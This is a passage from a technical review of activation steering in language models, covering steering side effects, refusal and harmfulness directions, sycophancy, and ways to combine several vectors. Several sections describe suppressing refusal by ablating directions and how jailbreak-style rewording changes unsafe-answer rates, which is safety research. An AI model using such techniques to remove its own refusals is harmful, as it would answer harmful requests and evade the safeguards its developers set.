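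| Extrinsic hallucination | Factual questions without a text | PreciseWikiQA |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand bias, posing as human, prolonging conversations | Four parts of DarkBench |
| Reasoning | Science and other exam questions, long documents | GPQA, ARC-C, LongBench v2 |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, distorting a user's opinion when rewording it | TruthfulQA, one part of DarkBench |
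| Normative judgement | Moral dilemmas, political statements | ETHICS, TwinViews-13k |

Siu and colleagues steered only the first five, to suppress refusal and to reduce each type of bias and hallucination. They did not try to increase refusal, because adding the refusal vector makes models refuse everything and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5 percent of the harmful requests. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA but never steered it, so the benchmark's closest equivalent to a truthfulness vector is a vector that reduces hallucination.

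Siu and colleagues compared five methods. DIM ablates a difference-of-means direction at every layer, setting the activations' component along it to zero. ACE uses the same kind of direction but sets the component to its average on the contrasting prompts. CAA adds a difference of means computed from two-choice questions. PCA adds the main axis of variation among the activations, and LAT adds the main axis of the differences between randomly paired activations, at several layers. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that worked best on validation prompts. In the standard setting, they discarded any choice that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1.

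Two formulas summarise the results. If y is the unsteered score on a data set and y′ the steered score, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target data sets

entanglement score = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all the other data sets)

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. For refusal, "improvement" means answering more harmful requests. The entanglement score is the typical size of the change in behaviours other than the one being steered. Improvements count as much as deteriorations, and large changes get extra weight because the changes are squared before they are averaged. One change of 30 percentage points among ten data sets gives the same score as ten changes of about 9.5 points.

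Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by the entanglement score, but the two are on different scales. If a data set's score rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the rise counts as 0.10 in effectiveness when that data set is the target, but only 0.01 in entanglement when it is not. The ratio therefore favours targets on which the model already does well. LAT has ratios above 7 for bias in Gemma and Qwen, close to the best ratios for refusal, although every method closed less than 20 percent of the gap on bias.

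### Which behaviours changed

Suppressing refusal worked best, with DIM and ACE achieving more than half of the possible change in Llama and Qwen. Reducing hallucination worked in only some models.

Social behaviours and normative judgement had the highest entanglement scores whichever behaviour was steered, at more than 10 percent in Llama and about 5 percent in the other two models. Reasoning scored below 2 percent in every case. Some individual changes were much larger than these averages, with social behaviours deteriorating by up to 76 percent. Suppressing refusal made models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. It also reduced accuracy on the moral dilemmas by up to 26 percent, but this drop was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen.

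Steering against hallucination shifted models' political views by as much as 25 percent to the right in one case and 28 percent to the left in another. Steering against intrinsic hallucination moved Gemma left and Llama right, so Gemma's results would not have predicted the direction of Llama's shift.

The comparison between social behaviours and reasoning is less certain than it looks, partly because each DarkBench set has only about 110 prompts. If rates are near one half and responses are independent, chance alone gives the difference between two runs a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Squaring the differences keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling out. A language model also judged these responses, and Siu and colleagues advise treating the DarkBench results as trends rather than precise measurements. However, chance cannot explain a change of 76 percent, and the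 moral and political sets are larger, with 750 prompts each.

Some of Llama's higher entanglement compared with Gemma's may simply reflect stronger steering. CAA, PCA and LAT added vectors of length one at strengths of at most 3. Joad and colleagues used a far higher strength in a Gemma model than in a Llama model, so these vectors were probably too weak to do much in Gemma. This problem does not apply to DIM and ACE, which have no strength to adjust.

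Siu and colleagues repeated the standard tests on two smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Suppressing refusal again affected social behaviours most. All the models answered in at most 64 tokens without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering can limit side effects by not steering most prompts. It compares each prompt's activation with a chosen condition vector and steers only if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. A vector that suppresses refusal would then act on prompts that look harmful but not on arithmetic questions.

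Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with their standard setting and with steering without a KL limit. Removing the limit made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled the entanglement score. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as steering without the limit, while its entanglement score stayed near the standard level. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added little entanglement. It did worse on bias because the bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration and the condition was met too often.

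Conditional steering reduces how often a cross-effect occurs but does not separate the two behaviours. If a vector lowers another behaviour's score by 20 points wherever it is applied, applying it to only 10 percent of prompts reduces the average drop to 2 points, but those prompts still get the full 20-point drop. This matters most for prompts that involve both behaviours, such as a nurse's question about a poison, where both truthfulness and refusal matter. Some cross-effects also remained large in the benchmark. Conditional steering against intrinsic hallucination still made Llama more willing to answer harmful requests, more explicitly biased and less accurate on moral dilemmas.

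### Superposition as a possible cause

Siu and colleagues suggest that these patterns may be explained by superposition, the overlap Gao and colleagues describe, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, three concepts in a plane could have directions 120 degrees apart. Moving an activation by 1 along one direction would then change its dot product with each of the other two by −0.5.

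Siu and colleagues present superposition only as a hypothesis, and they measured only behaviour. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to identify the overlapping features behind a particular cross-effect and show that the steering vector contains them. The theory of how features are arranged in superposition also comes mostly from small artificial models.

The data also fit explanations other than superposition. A vector can pick up unrelated differences between the prompts used to make it, or later layers can mix behaviours that were separate where the vector was added. In Llama, vectors made with PCA and CAA both reduced extrinsic hallucination, but the PCA vector also reduced intrinsic hallucination while the CAA vector increased it. At least some side effects therefore depend on the choice of vector, and a developer may be able to avoid them by choosing another. This result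 is also compatible with superposition, because two vectors for the same behaviour can overlap with different features.

### Ordinary steering vectors also change refusal

Refusal can change even when a developer steers a trait that seems unrelated. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. It measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, both when they were worded plainly and when they were reworded to get past the model's refusals.

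On plain requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. On reworded requests, the largest changes were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made unsafe answers more common, as one might expect of a more compliant model. But a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less common.

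Li and colleagues attribute these effects to the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction. For each vector, they measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction and the change in unsafe answers per unit of steering strength. The correlation between the two was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors pointing along the refusal direction made the models safer and vectors pointing against it made them less safe. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no relationship. Its reported correlation and p-value imply that the analysis covered only about nine vectors. With nine vectors, a correlation of −0.93 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.70 to −0.99.

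In the Qwen models, a vector aligned with refusal also made the models refuse benign requests more often, while a vector pointing the opposite way made them do so less often. These vectors seem to change how readily the models refuse overall, rather than how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

To test whether the overlap caused the effect, Li and colleagues ablated the refusal direction from each vector before adding it. This shrank the average change in unsafe answers by only 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models, so the overlap was not the whole cause. In Qwen 14B, for example, the average change on one kind of reworded request fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

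A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction can predict its effect on compliance well even when the overlap causes only a small part of that effect. Suppose that compliance involves several directions and that a vector with more of one usually has more of the others. The overlap with the refusal direction then indicates how much the vector affects compliance overall, but removing it leaves the components along the other directions. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal has more than one dimension, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that later layers may recreate the removed component. A developer can therefore use the cosine as an easily computed warning sign, but cannot make a vector safe just by making it orthogonal to the refusal direction.

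### Harmfulness and refusal

Some closely related behaviours seem separable. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that judging a request to be harmful and refusing it correspond to different directions in a model's activations.

They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the instruction. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted were close to those for other harmful requests. By the end of the prompt, they were close to those for harmless requests that the model accepted. Activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused were close to those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, and to those for refused harmful requests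 at the end of the prompt. The activations therefore reflected harmfulness at the first position and the coming refusal at the second.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Yet steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so steering harmfulness clearly affects refusal too.

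To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that, of the two, only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm.

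The experiment shows that the two directions do different things, but it is weaker evidence that steering refusal leaves the judgement unchanged, because "No" is also a typical refusal word. Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal direction directly promotes such words, and that it changed the answer to "No" even for a clearly harmful request. If a vector produces "No" for both harmful and harmless requests, the answer doesn't show how the model judged them. A test with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", whose meanings are swapped halfway through would be more informative.

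*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports other evidence for separate representations. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness representation. The harmfulness direction also varied between types of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested three related behaviours. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, and genuine agreement means repeating a true one. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, whether or not the claim is true. They used only arithmetic problems and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user made no claim.

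They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and added it at one layer at a time. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour across layers, and the average of the largest change in either of the other two, in percentage points:

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
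| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Most of the cross-effects are small, though praise in Llama is an exception. How selectively steering works also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-30B, steering began to work selectively at around layer 20. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine about 0.99). The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose again from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both agreement directions throughout.

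The evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate has a weakness, because a single control for agreement in general would produce the same pattern. The unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered sycophantic agreement only upwards and genuine agreement only downwards. Turning a single control up would make the model accept more false claims, but its agreement with true claims could not rise. Turning it down would make the model reject true claims, but its agreement with false claims could barely fall.

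The harder tests partly avoid this problem. On 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8 percent of its answers before steering, so steering could raise or lower this rate. The vector for sycophantic agreement changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed the others, and the vector for genuine agreement did so 2.9 times as much. The separation is moderate, because the effects on other behaviours were up to about a third of the intended effect.

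On SYCON-Bench, where a user presses a false belief over several turns, the sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine vector. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 with the sycophantic vector and 0.10 with the genuine one.

Praise is more clearly separate from agreement than the two kinds of agreement are from each other. When the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards, praise barely changed, and the limits that affect the two kinds of agreement could not have hidden a rise. Tests of praise in natural conversations are still missing.

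These results also explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with a single vector. If the examples mix agreement and praise, the difference-of-means vector combines the two, so steering with it changes both. The fact that one vector changes two behaviours is therefore not evidence that the model represents them as one.

### Side effects that follow from the concepts

Some cross-effects should occur even with a perfect steering vector. When a user makes a false claim, the model's answer is truthful, repeats the claim, or is wrong in some other way. Suppose these make up 60, 30 and 10 percent of answers. If steering raises the truthful share to 85 percent, at most 15 percent of answers can repeat the claim, so sycophantic agreement must fall by at least 15 points. A developer could remove this cross-effect only by giving up some of the gain in truthfulness.

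Praise has no such fixed relationship with truthfulness. A model can call the user brilliant and still give the right answer to 18 − 12. But calling a poor essay excellent is untrue, so a model that is more truthful in a broad sense should flatter less while still praising good work. The praise readout used by Vennemeyer and colleagues counts deserved and undeserved praise alike, so it cannot show whether a model has cut back on flattery or on praise for good work.

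Judging a request harmful is a reason to refuse it, but not part of what refusal means. Steering a model's judgement of harm is therefore expected to affect refusal. If steering makes the model judge a cake recipe dangerous, refusing is the appropriate response to that mistaken judgement. But a model can also decline a request without considering it harmful, so it would be a fault if steering refusal changed the model's judgements of harm.

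Several results in *SteeringSafety* may also arise because the readouts overlap. In one part of FaithEval, the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model scores a point by following the text. Steering towards a higher score can therefore make the model defer to whatever text it is given, which is close to sycophancy and may conflict with truthfulness. In another part, the model scores a point by declining to answer when the text lacks the necessary information, so suppressing refusal could lower that score without making the model more likely to invent facts.

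The political shifts are harder to justify this way. If reducing hallucination naturally changed a model's political leaning, Gemma and Llama should have shifted in the same direction. They shifted in opposite directions, which suggests a fault in the vectors or in how each model responds to them.

When the concepts alone don't show whether a side effect is avoidable, a developer can compare steering with another way of producing the same change. For example, a truthfulness vector might raise truthful answers by 10 points and lower refusals of harmful requests by 6. If an instruction to be accurate gives the same 10-point gain but lowers refusals by only 1 point, the other 5 points of the drop are probably avoidable. The instruction may have side effects of its own, so it is best to try several.

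Separate control is sometimes undesirable. If a model recognises a request as harmful but answers it anyway, the link between its judgement and refusal is too weak. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions in the prompt and during the response. In tests against six other safety methods, the method gave the best balance between robustness to misuse, general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests.

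## Applying several steering vectors at once

Testing vectors one at a time shows their cross-effects but not their combined effect. The simplest way to combine two vectors is to add both to the activation. The two are separate controls under the group definition whenever neither is a multiple of the other. Only experiments can show whether the model's answers follow each control separately, and their results so far conflict.

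### Plain addition

The early evidence was mixed, as Kang and colleagues describe. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024), van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots summed vectors for several safety-related concepts into one and found that the behaviours mostly interfered with each other. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) had more success by injecting each vector at a different layer, but they combined only two constraints, in one model and on a small set of prompts. Using separate layers cannot fully explain the difference, because Cao and colleagues (2024) partly succeeded in combining vectors for wealth and power at a single layer.

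Kang and colleagues tested steering at separate layers more widely, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion. They made language vectors from 260 sentences in each of ten languages, and a conciseness vector from 540 pairs of prompts, one with an instruction such as "Be concise" and one without. They scaled every vector to length one, tried each alone at four layers and five strengths, and kept settings that worked well. In the smaller Llama model, which has 32 layers, they steered language at layer 6 with strength 4 and conciseness at layer 14 with strength 6.

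Three scores measured success. One was the share of answers that a language classifier assigned to the target language with more than 95 percent confidence, and another was a judge model's rating of relevance. The third was

conciseness = 1 − min(steered length / baseline length, 1)

Kang and colleagues combined the scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.54.

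Adding both vectors produced short answers in other languages, but on average this worked less well than asking the model for a brief answer in the target language. The results varied widely between languages and were weakest in the smaller Llama model. Combining language with a third, safety-related attribute was more reliable and beat prompting on average in all four models. Steering all three attributes together also beat prompting in every model, though results varied more between languages than with either pair.

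Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal. Most of the cosines between their vectors were close to zero, but language and conciseness, which combined less reliably, had a slight positive cosine in the late layers. This is weak evidence, because they added the vectors at early and middle layers, where these two did not overlap. Bhandari and colleagues found with personality traits that even when vectors are exactly orthogonal, steering with one can change the behaviour another is meant to control.

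The overlap was also larger for languages that need more tokens for the same text, which suggests another explanation. Suppose the baseline is a 100-token English answer and the target language needs twice as many tokens. An answer with half the content would also take 100 tokens and score zero for conciseness, so the language vector would appear to weaken the conciseness vector even if both worked perfectly.

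The experiment also does not show that vectors need separate layers. Kang and colleagues did not repeat the pair tests with both vectors at the same layer, and in the three-attribute test, two of the three vectors shared a layer in every model.

### Combining writing preferences

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, reached a more negative conclusion. They made 36 vectors for stylistic preferences, such as rhyme, emojis and a formal tone, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector alone, they chose the layer (16 or 20) and strength that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then combined pairs of vectors in several ways:

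- Orthogonalised sum: remove from one vector its component along the other, then add both at their own strengths.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own best layer, or at neighbouring layers if the best layer is the same.
- Tuned mean: multiply each vector by its own strength and average the results.
- Unit mean: scale both vectors to length one, average them and multiply by a shared strength.

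The table shows how much the average trait score changed compared with steering each trait alone, on a scale of 100 points, and how coherent the answers were:

| Method | Qwen, trait change | Qwen, coherence | Llama, trait change | Llama, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised sum | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
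| Unit mean, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit mean, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression, and only the unit means kept the text coherent. The other methods gave similar results partly because the orthogonalised sum and the tuned mean both reduce to the different-layers method when two traits have different best layers.

These losses probably include a real interaction. If A is the rhyme vector, B is the emoji vector and T is the score for rhyme, then

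T(both) − T(A) = [T(B) − T(neither)] + interaction

The term in square brackets is the cross-effect of the emoji vector on rhyme. If the model almost never rhymes without steering, the emoji vector cannot make it rhyme much less, so this cross-effect cannot be strongly negative. If T(both) is then far below T(A), nearly all of the loss must come from the interaction.

For the unit means, however, weaker steering also contributes to the loss. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared strength to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. With two traits, each vector is added at about its original length, or a strength of 1. When they tuned the vectors separately, their first search covered strengths from 1 to 5. The unit means may be more coherent only because they change the activations less.

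The same calculation partly explains the results with more traits. If n orthogonal unit vectors share a strength α, each one contributes α/n and the total shift has length α/√n. Going from two traits to four halves each trait's contribution and shortens the total shift by 29 percent. In the experiment, coherence under the unit means rose as traits were added, while expression fell. With four traits, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the shared strength with the number of traits, which adds another setting to tune.

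Some of the weakness in the four-trait tests came from the change of task rather than from combining vectors. The vectors came from answers to general questions, but the tests asked for summaries and emails. Many vectors worked less well on these new tasks even when used alone.

### Extracting one vector for two concepts

Adding two vectors might fail because the model represents the combination differently from its parts. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* by extracting a direction for each combination directly and comparing it with the directions for the single concepts. Their concepts were eight tendencies from Carl Jung's personality theory, such as introverted thinking and extroverted intuition. They used the theory only for labels and do not claim that their results support it.

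They first generated self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters. A model played each character and filled in a questionnaire, which gave the character a score on all eight tendencies. For a single tendency, the steering direction was the difference in mean activation between the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. For a pair, Zai and colleagues added the two scores, ranked the characters again and took the same difference. They then looked for the weights that best reproduced the joint direction u₁₂ from the single ones:

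u₁₂ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + r

The residual r is the part that no combination of the single directions can reproduce. If the four activations for a pair of concepts formed an exact parallelogram, as the group definition requires, r would be zero. The table gives the average length of r over twelve pairs, when u₁₂ has length one:

| Direction to be reproduced | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
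| Joint direction for the same two tendencies | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Joint direction for two other tendencies | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Random direction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The joint directions are therefore close to combinations of the single ones but not equal to them. A residual of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 percent of the joint direction's squared length and puts it about 22 degrees from the plane of the single directions, though Zai and colleagues call the residuals substantial. Residuals for individual pairs in Llama ranged from 0.24 to 0.65. The low average in Gemma is not clear evidence of better composition, because for half of the pairs the joint direction was almost the same as one of the single directions.

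Part of the residual may be noise, because each direction comes from only twenty characters, and the characters used for a pair may differ from those used for each tendency alone. Extracting one tendency's direction twice, from different sets of characters, would show how large a residual arises by chance.

Zai and colleagues steered Llama with a joint direction for one pair of concepts, and both questionnaire scores moved. They did not test whether the best combination of the single vectors would have done the same. This cannot be determined from the geometry alone, because a small difference between the joint direction and that combination may have a large effect on the answers or none.

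### Why the results differ

For each vector, Subbiah and colleagues chose the strongest setting that still gave coherent text, which left little room to add a second vector without losing coherence. Kang and colleagues chose settings that best balanced the intended effect with relevance. Vectors tuned for the maximum effect are more likely to damage the text when combined, even if the concepts do not conflict.

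The size of the combined shift also depends on the angle between the vectors. If both have length one and their cosine is c, their sum has length √(2 + 2c) and a component of 1 + c along each vector. With the cosines that Ghasemi and colleagues found between conversational tones, adding "expert" to "concise" reduces the shift along each vector by 45 percent. Adding "empathetic" to "casual" increases the shift along each by 46 percent, and the total shift is 1.71 times as long as either vector. If the vectors are orthogonal, the shift along each is unchanged, but the total is still 1.41 times as long as either vector.

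Adding vectors without first scaling them to the same length creates a further imbalance, because the longest one dominates the sum. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the lengths varied considerably across layers and that different traits had the longest vector at different layers. The same pair of vectors could therefore favour one trait at layer 10 and the other at layer 20.

The choice of layers may matter more because each vector works best at a particular depth than because it keeps the vectors apart. A vector added at layer 6 still affects the computation at layer 14. Kang and colleagues placed the language and conciseness vectors at least eight layers apart, while Subbiah and colleagues kept all their vectors within four layers of each other.

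Sometimes the goals themselves conflict, and no choice of vectors can remove the conflict. In the experiment by Subbiah and colleagues, one set of preferences combined headers and sub-headers with the style of a tweet. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) mention in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* that German conflicts with title case, because German capitalises all nouns anyway.

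Whether steering vectors interfere also depends on the model's default behavior. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested pairs of personality vectors and found destructive interference only when steering could change both traits. Traits that the model already showed by default acted as anchors. A developer who tests only these default traits could wrongly conclude that combining vectors is safe.

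Finally, the studies define success differently. Radevski and colleagues count an answer as successful only if it shows every requested behaviour. If two behaviours each succeed in 80 percent of answers, independently of each other, both succeed in 64 percent, and three such behaviours all succeed in 51 percent. The score therefore falls as behaviours are added, even when the behaviours don't interfere with each other. A harmonic mean falls less in such cases, and an average over traits does not fall.

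Radevski and colleagues criticise earlier work for not comparing against the simplest alternative, writing all the requirements in the prompt. Their method trains special input tokens for the behaviours and another that means "and". They report that it combined behaviours such as length, format and language better than instructions or activation steering did. Because the tokens come in a sequence, they also measure how much token order affects the success rate.

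### Choosing which tokens to steer

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to simply adding the vectors. A new method can improve the joint result by making two controls independent, so that each has the same effect whatever the setting of the other, or by finding a better compromise between controls that still affect each other. Either could produce a higher joint score, so the two-by-two design described earlier is needed to distinguish them.

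Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-Steer, which decides separately for each token how strongly to apply each vector. For attribute t, a gate computes

Gₜ(a) = σ(wₜ·a + bₜ)

where a is the output of the attention part at one layer and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The method then adds all the vectors, weighted by their gates:

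a′ = a + G₁(a)θ₁ + … + G_T(a)θ_T

and rescales the result to the original length of a. Training adjusts the vectors θ and the gates to reduce a weighted sum of four penalties:

- the difference between the distribution of edited activations from undesirable answers and the distribution of activations from desirable answers
- the gate values on desirable answers, which need no correction
- the gate values on undesirable answers, so that only the relevant vectors act on each token
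- the squared cosines between the vectors for different attributes

Nguyen and colleagues trained the method on truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. The table shows accuracy on the three benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 52.7 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| LITO, the strongest other steering method on TruthfulQA and BBQ | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
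| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

The closest comparison to plain addition is Inference-Time Intervention, which Nguyen and colleagues trained on the pooled examples for all three attributes. They did not test adding three separately extracted vectors, so their method's gain over plain addition is unknown.

Making the vectors orthogonal improved accuracy on TruthfulQA only slightly. Accuracy was 53.8 percent with only the first penalty. Adding the penalty on cosines raised it to 54.4 percent, while adding the penalty on gates for undesirable answers raised it to 56.7 percent. Choosing where to steer therefore seems to matter more than orthogonality, at least on this benchmark.

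The checks on untargeted behaviour were limited. MAT-Steer's open-ended answers to TruthfulQA were closer to the correct reference answers than Inference-Time Intervention's were. MAT-Steer also scored 56.9 percent on the part of FaithEval in which a supplied text contradicts common knowledge, compared with 51.2 percent for a fine-tuned model. That result is hard to interpret because the answer marked correct contradicts the text in one published example (leaves grow at the top of trees to capture sunlight, not to collect water) but follows it in another (a branch floats because wood is magnetic).

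MAT-Steer raised all three target scores at once, but this does not show that the vectors act independently, because Nguyen and colleagues do not report how the truthfulness vector alone changes toxicity or bias. Rescaling also couples the vectors, because a stronger push along one leaves less of the fixed length for the others. In a separate test of five qualities of good answers, MAT-Steer won 71.6 percent of comparisons against Inference-Time Intervention. The method with the higher average score won each comparison, so a gain in helpfulness could hide a loss in correctness.

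### Steering with a joint classifier

Instead of keeping one vector per attribute, K-Steering uses a single classifier that recognises all of them. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to identify the tone or debating style of an answer from its activations. To steer, they define a loss

L = average score of unwanted classes − average score of wanted classes

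and move the activation in the direction that reduces it fastest:

a′ = a − α∇L

K-Steering can take one gradient step or several smaller ones. If the classifier had no hidden layers, each class score would be a fixed weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so the gradient would be the same everywhere. K-Steering would then add the average of the wanted classes' weight vectors, much like ordinary steering. With hidden layers, the steering direction depends on the current activation, so the method can adjust to changes that other influences have already made to the activation.

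Oozeer and colleagues compared a single step with an average of difference-of-means vectors. For both methods and every combination of classes, they searched for the largest strength that kept the text coherent, so averaging did not put the vectors at a disadvantage. A second classifier, trained on separate data, measured how much the probability of the wanted tones rose in the final layer. The table shows the results for six tones, in the order OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B:

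| Wanted tones | Averaged vectors | K-Steering | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.11, 0.12, 0.24 | 0.37, 0.17, 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Two | 0.13, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.21, 0.17, 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Three | 0.04, 0.00, 0.03 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.17 |

The last column follows from the scoring. The six tone probabilities sum to one, so they average 1/6 before steering, and the average for n wanted tones cannot exceed 1/n afterwards. The largest possible rise therefore shrinks as n grows, which explains much of the apparent decline from one tone to three. In OLMo, K-Steering achieved about 44 percent of the possible rise for one tone, 63 percent for two and 54 percent for three.

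K-Steering did better in every row of the table except for two tones in Mistral, but the measure may favour it because the scoring classifier has the same design as the one used for steering. As a check, Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the cases where the two methods differed most. Its choice matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases, and at least that many matches would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time. With three wanted classes, the judge chose the averaged vectors in three of five cases. When they steered at every layer instead of one, neither method was clearly better.

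The main test of effects beyond the target tones used 171 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. K-Steering left accuracy exactly unchanged in both models tested, while averaged vectors lowered it by up to 4.5 points. K-Steering's accuracy was the same with one, two or three tones, which suggests that it hardly changed the models' answers to these questions.

The loss function lets a developer list classes to avoid, which could suppress a known side effect. But this computes the controls together, so the push for one tone depends on which others the developer has selected. The scores also cannot show that the controls are independent, because the probabilities sum to one and raising one tone must lower at least one other.

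### Training gates together

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep ordinary difference-of-means directions and learn only their strengths. At each layer, the gate for a direction d computes

α(x) = w·x + b

and the method adds α(x)d to the activation x. Unlike the gates in MAT-Steer, these can be negative, so a gate can push against its own direction when the activation already expresses the attribute strongly enough.

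Gurgurov and colleagues first train each gate alone, using example answers that show its attribute. They then switch on two gates together and train both on answers that show both attributes, so that each gate can adjust to the changes the other causes. In a sequential version, they keep the first gate's parameters fixed and train only the second.

They tested nine languages combined with fourteen behavioural directions, such as formal or informal and funny or serious, which makes 126 pairs. The table gives the average score over nine models, as a harmonic mean that includes relevance:

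| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant-strength addition | 49.6 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Sequentially trained gates | 78.3 |
| Jointly trained gates | 82.5 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |

Among these methods, jointly trained gates improved most over plain addition. Letting the strengths depend on the activation added 15.2 points, and training the gates together added another 17.7. Jointly trained gates also scored at least 80 in every model when they combined a language, a style and a safety-related behaviour. The comparison is not entirely even, because constant-strength addition and ORBIT were fitted without examples of the combined behaviour. K-Steering and ORBIT both did slightly worse than plain addition here, so their advantages in other experiments may not carry over to new tasks. Gurgurov and colleagues also tried MAT-Steer but could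 not tune it well, and the second attribute often had little visible effect. They do not conclude that the method is ineffective in general.

Across four benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning in two Llama models, average accuracy was 70.7 percent without steering. Adding two vectors at constant strength reduced it to 41.6 percent, while using the jointly trained gates reduced it only to 63.9 percent. The gates therefore do much less damage to these abilities, but the benchmarks do not measure how a pair of vectors affects behaviours other than the targets. None of the combinations paired truthfulness with refusal.

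The gates work by adapting to each other, not by becoming independent. In Llama-3.1-8B, joint training raised the average product of the two gates' strengths from 0.08 to 0.46, so the gates acted together more strongly. The share of cases in which both had the same sign fell from 71 to 39 percent. Gurgurov and colleagues also report an interference ratio:

length of the combined shift / sum of the lengths of the separate shifts

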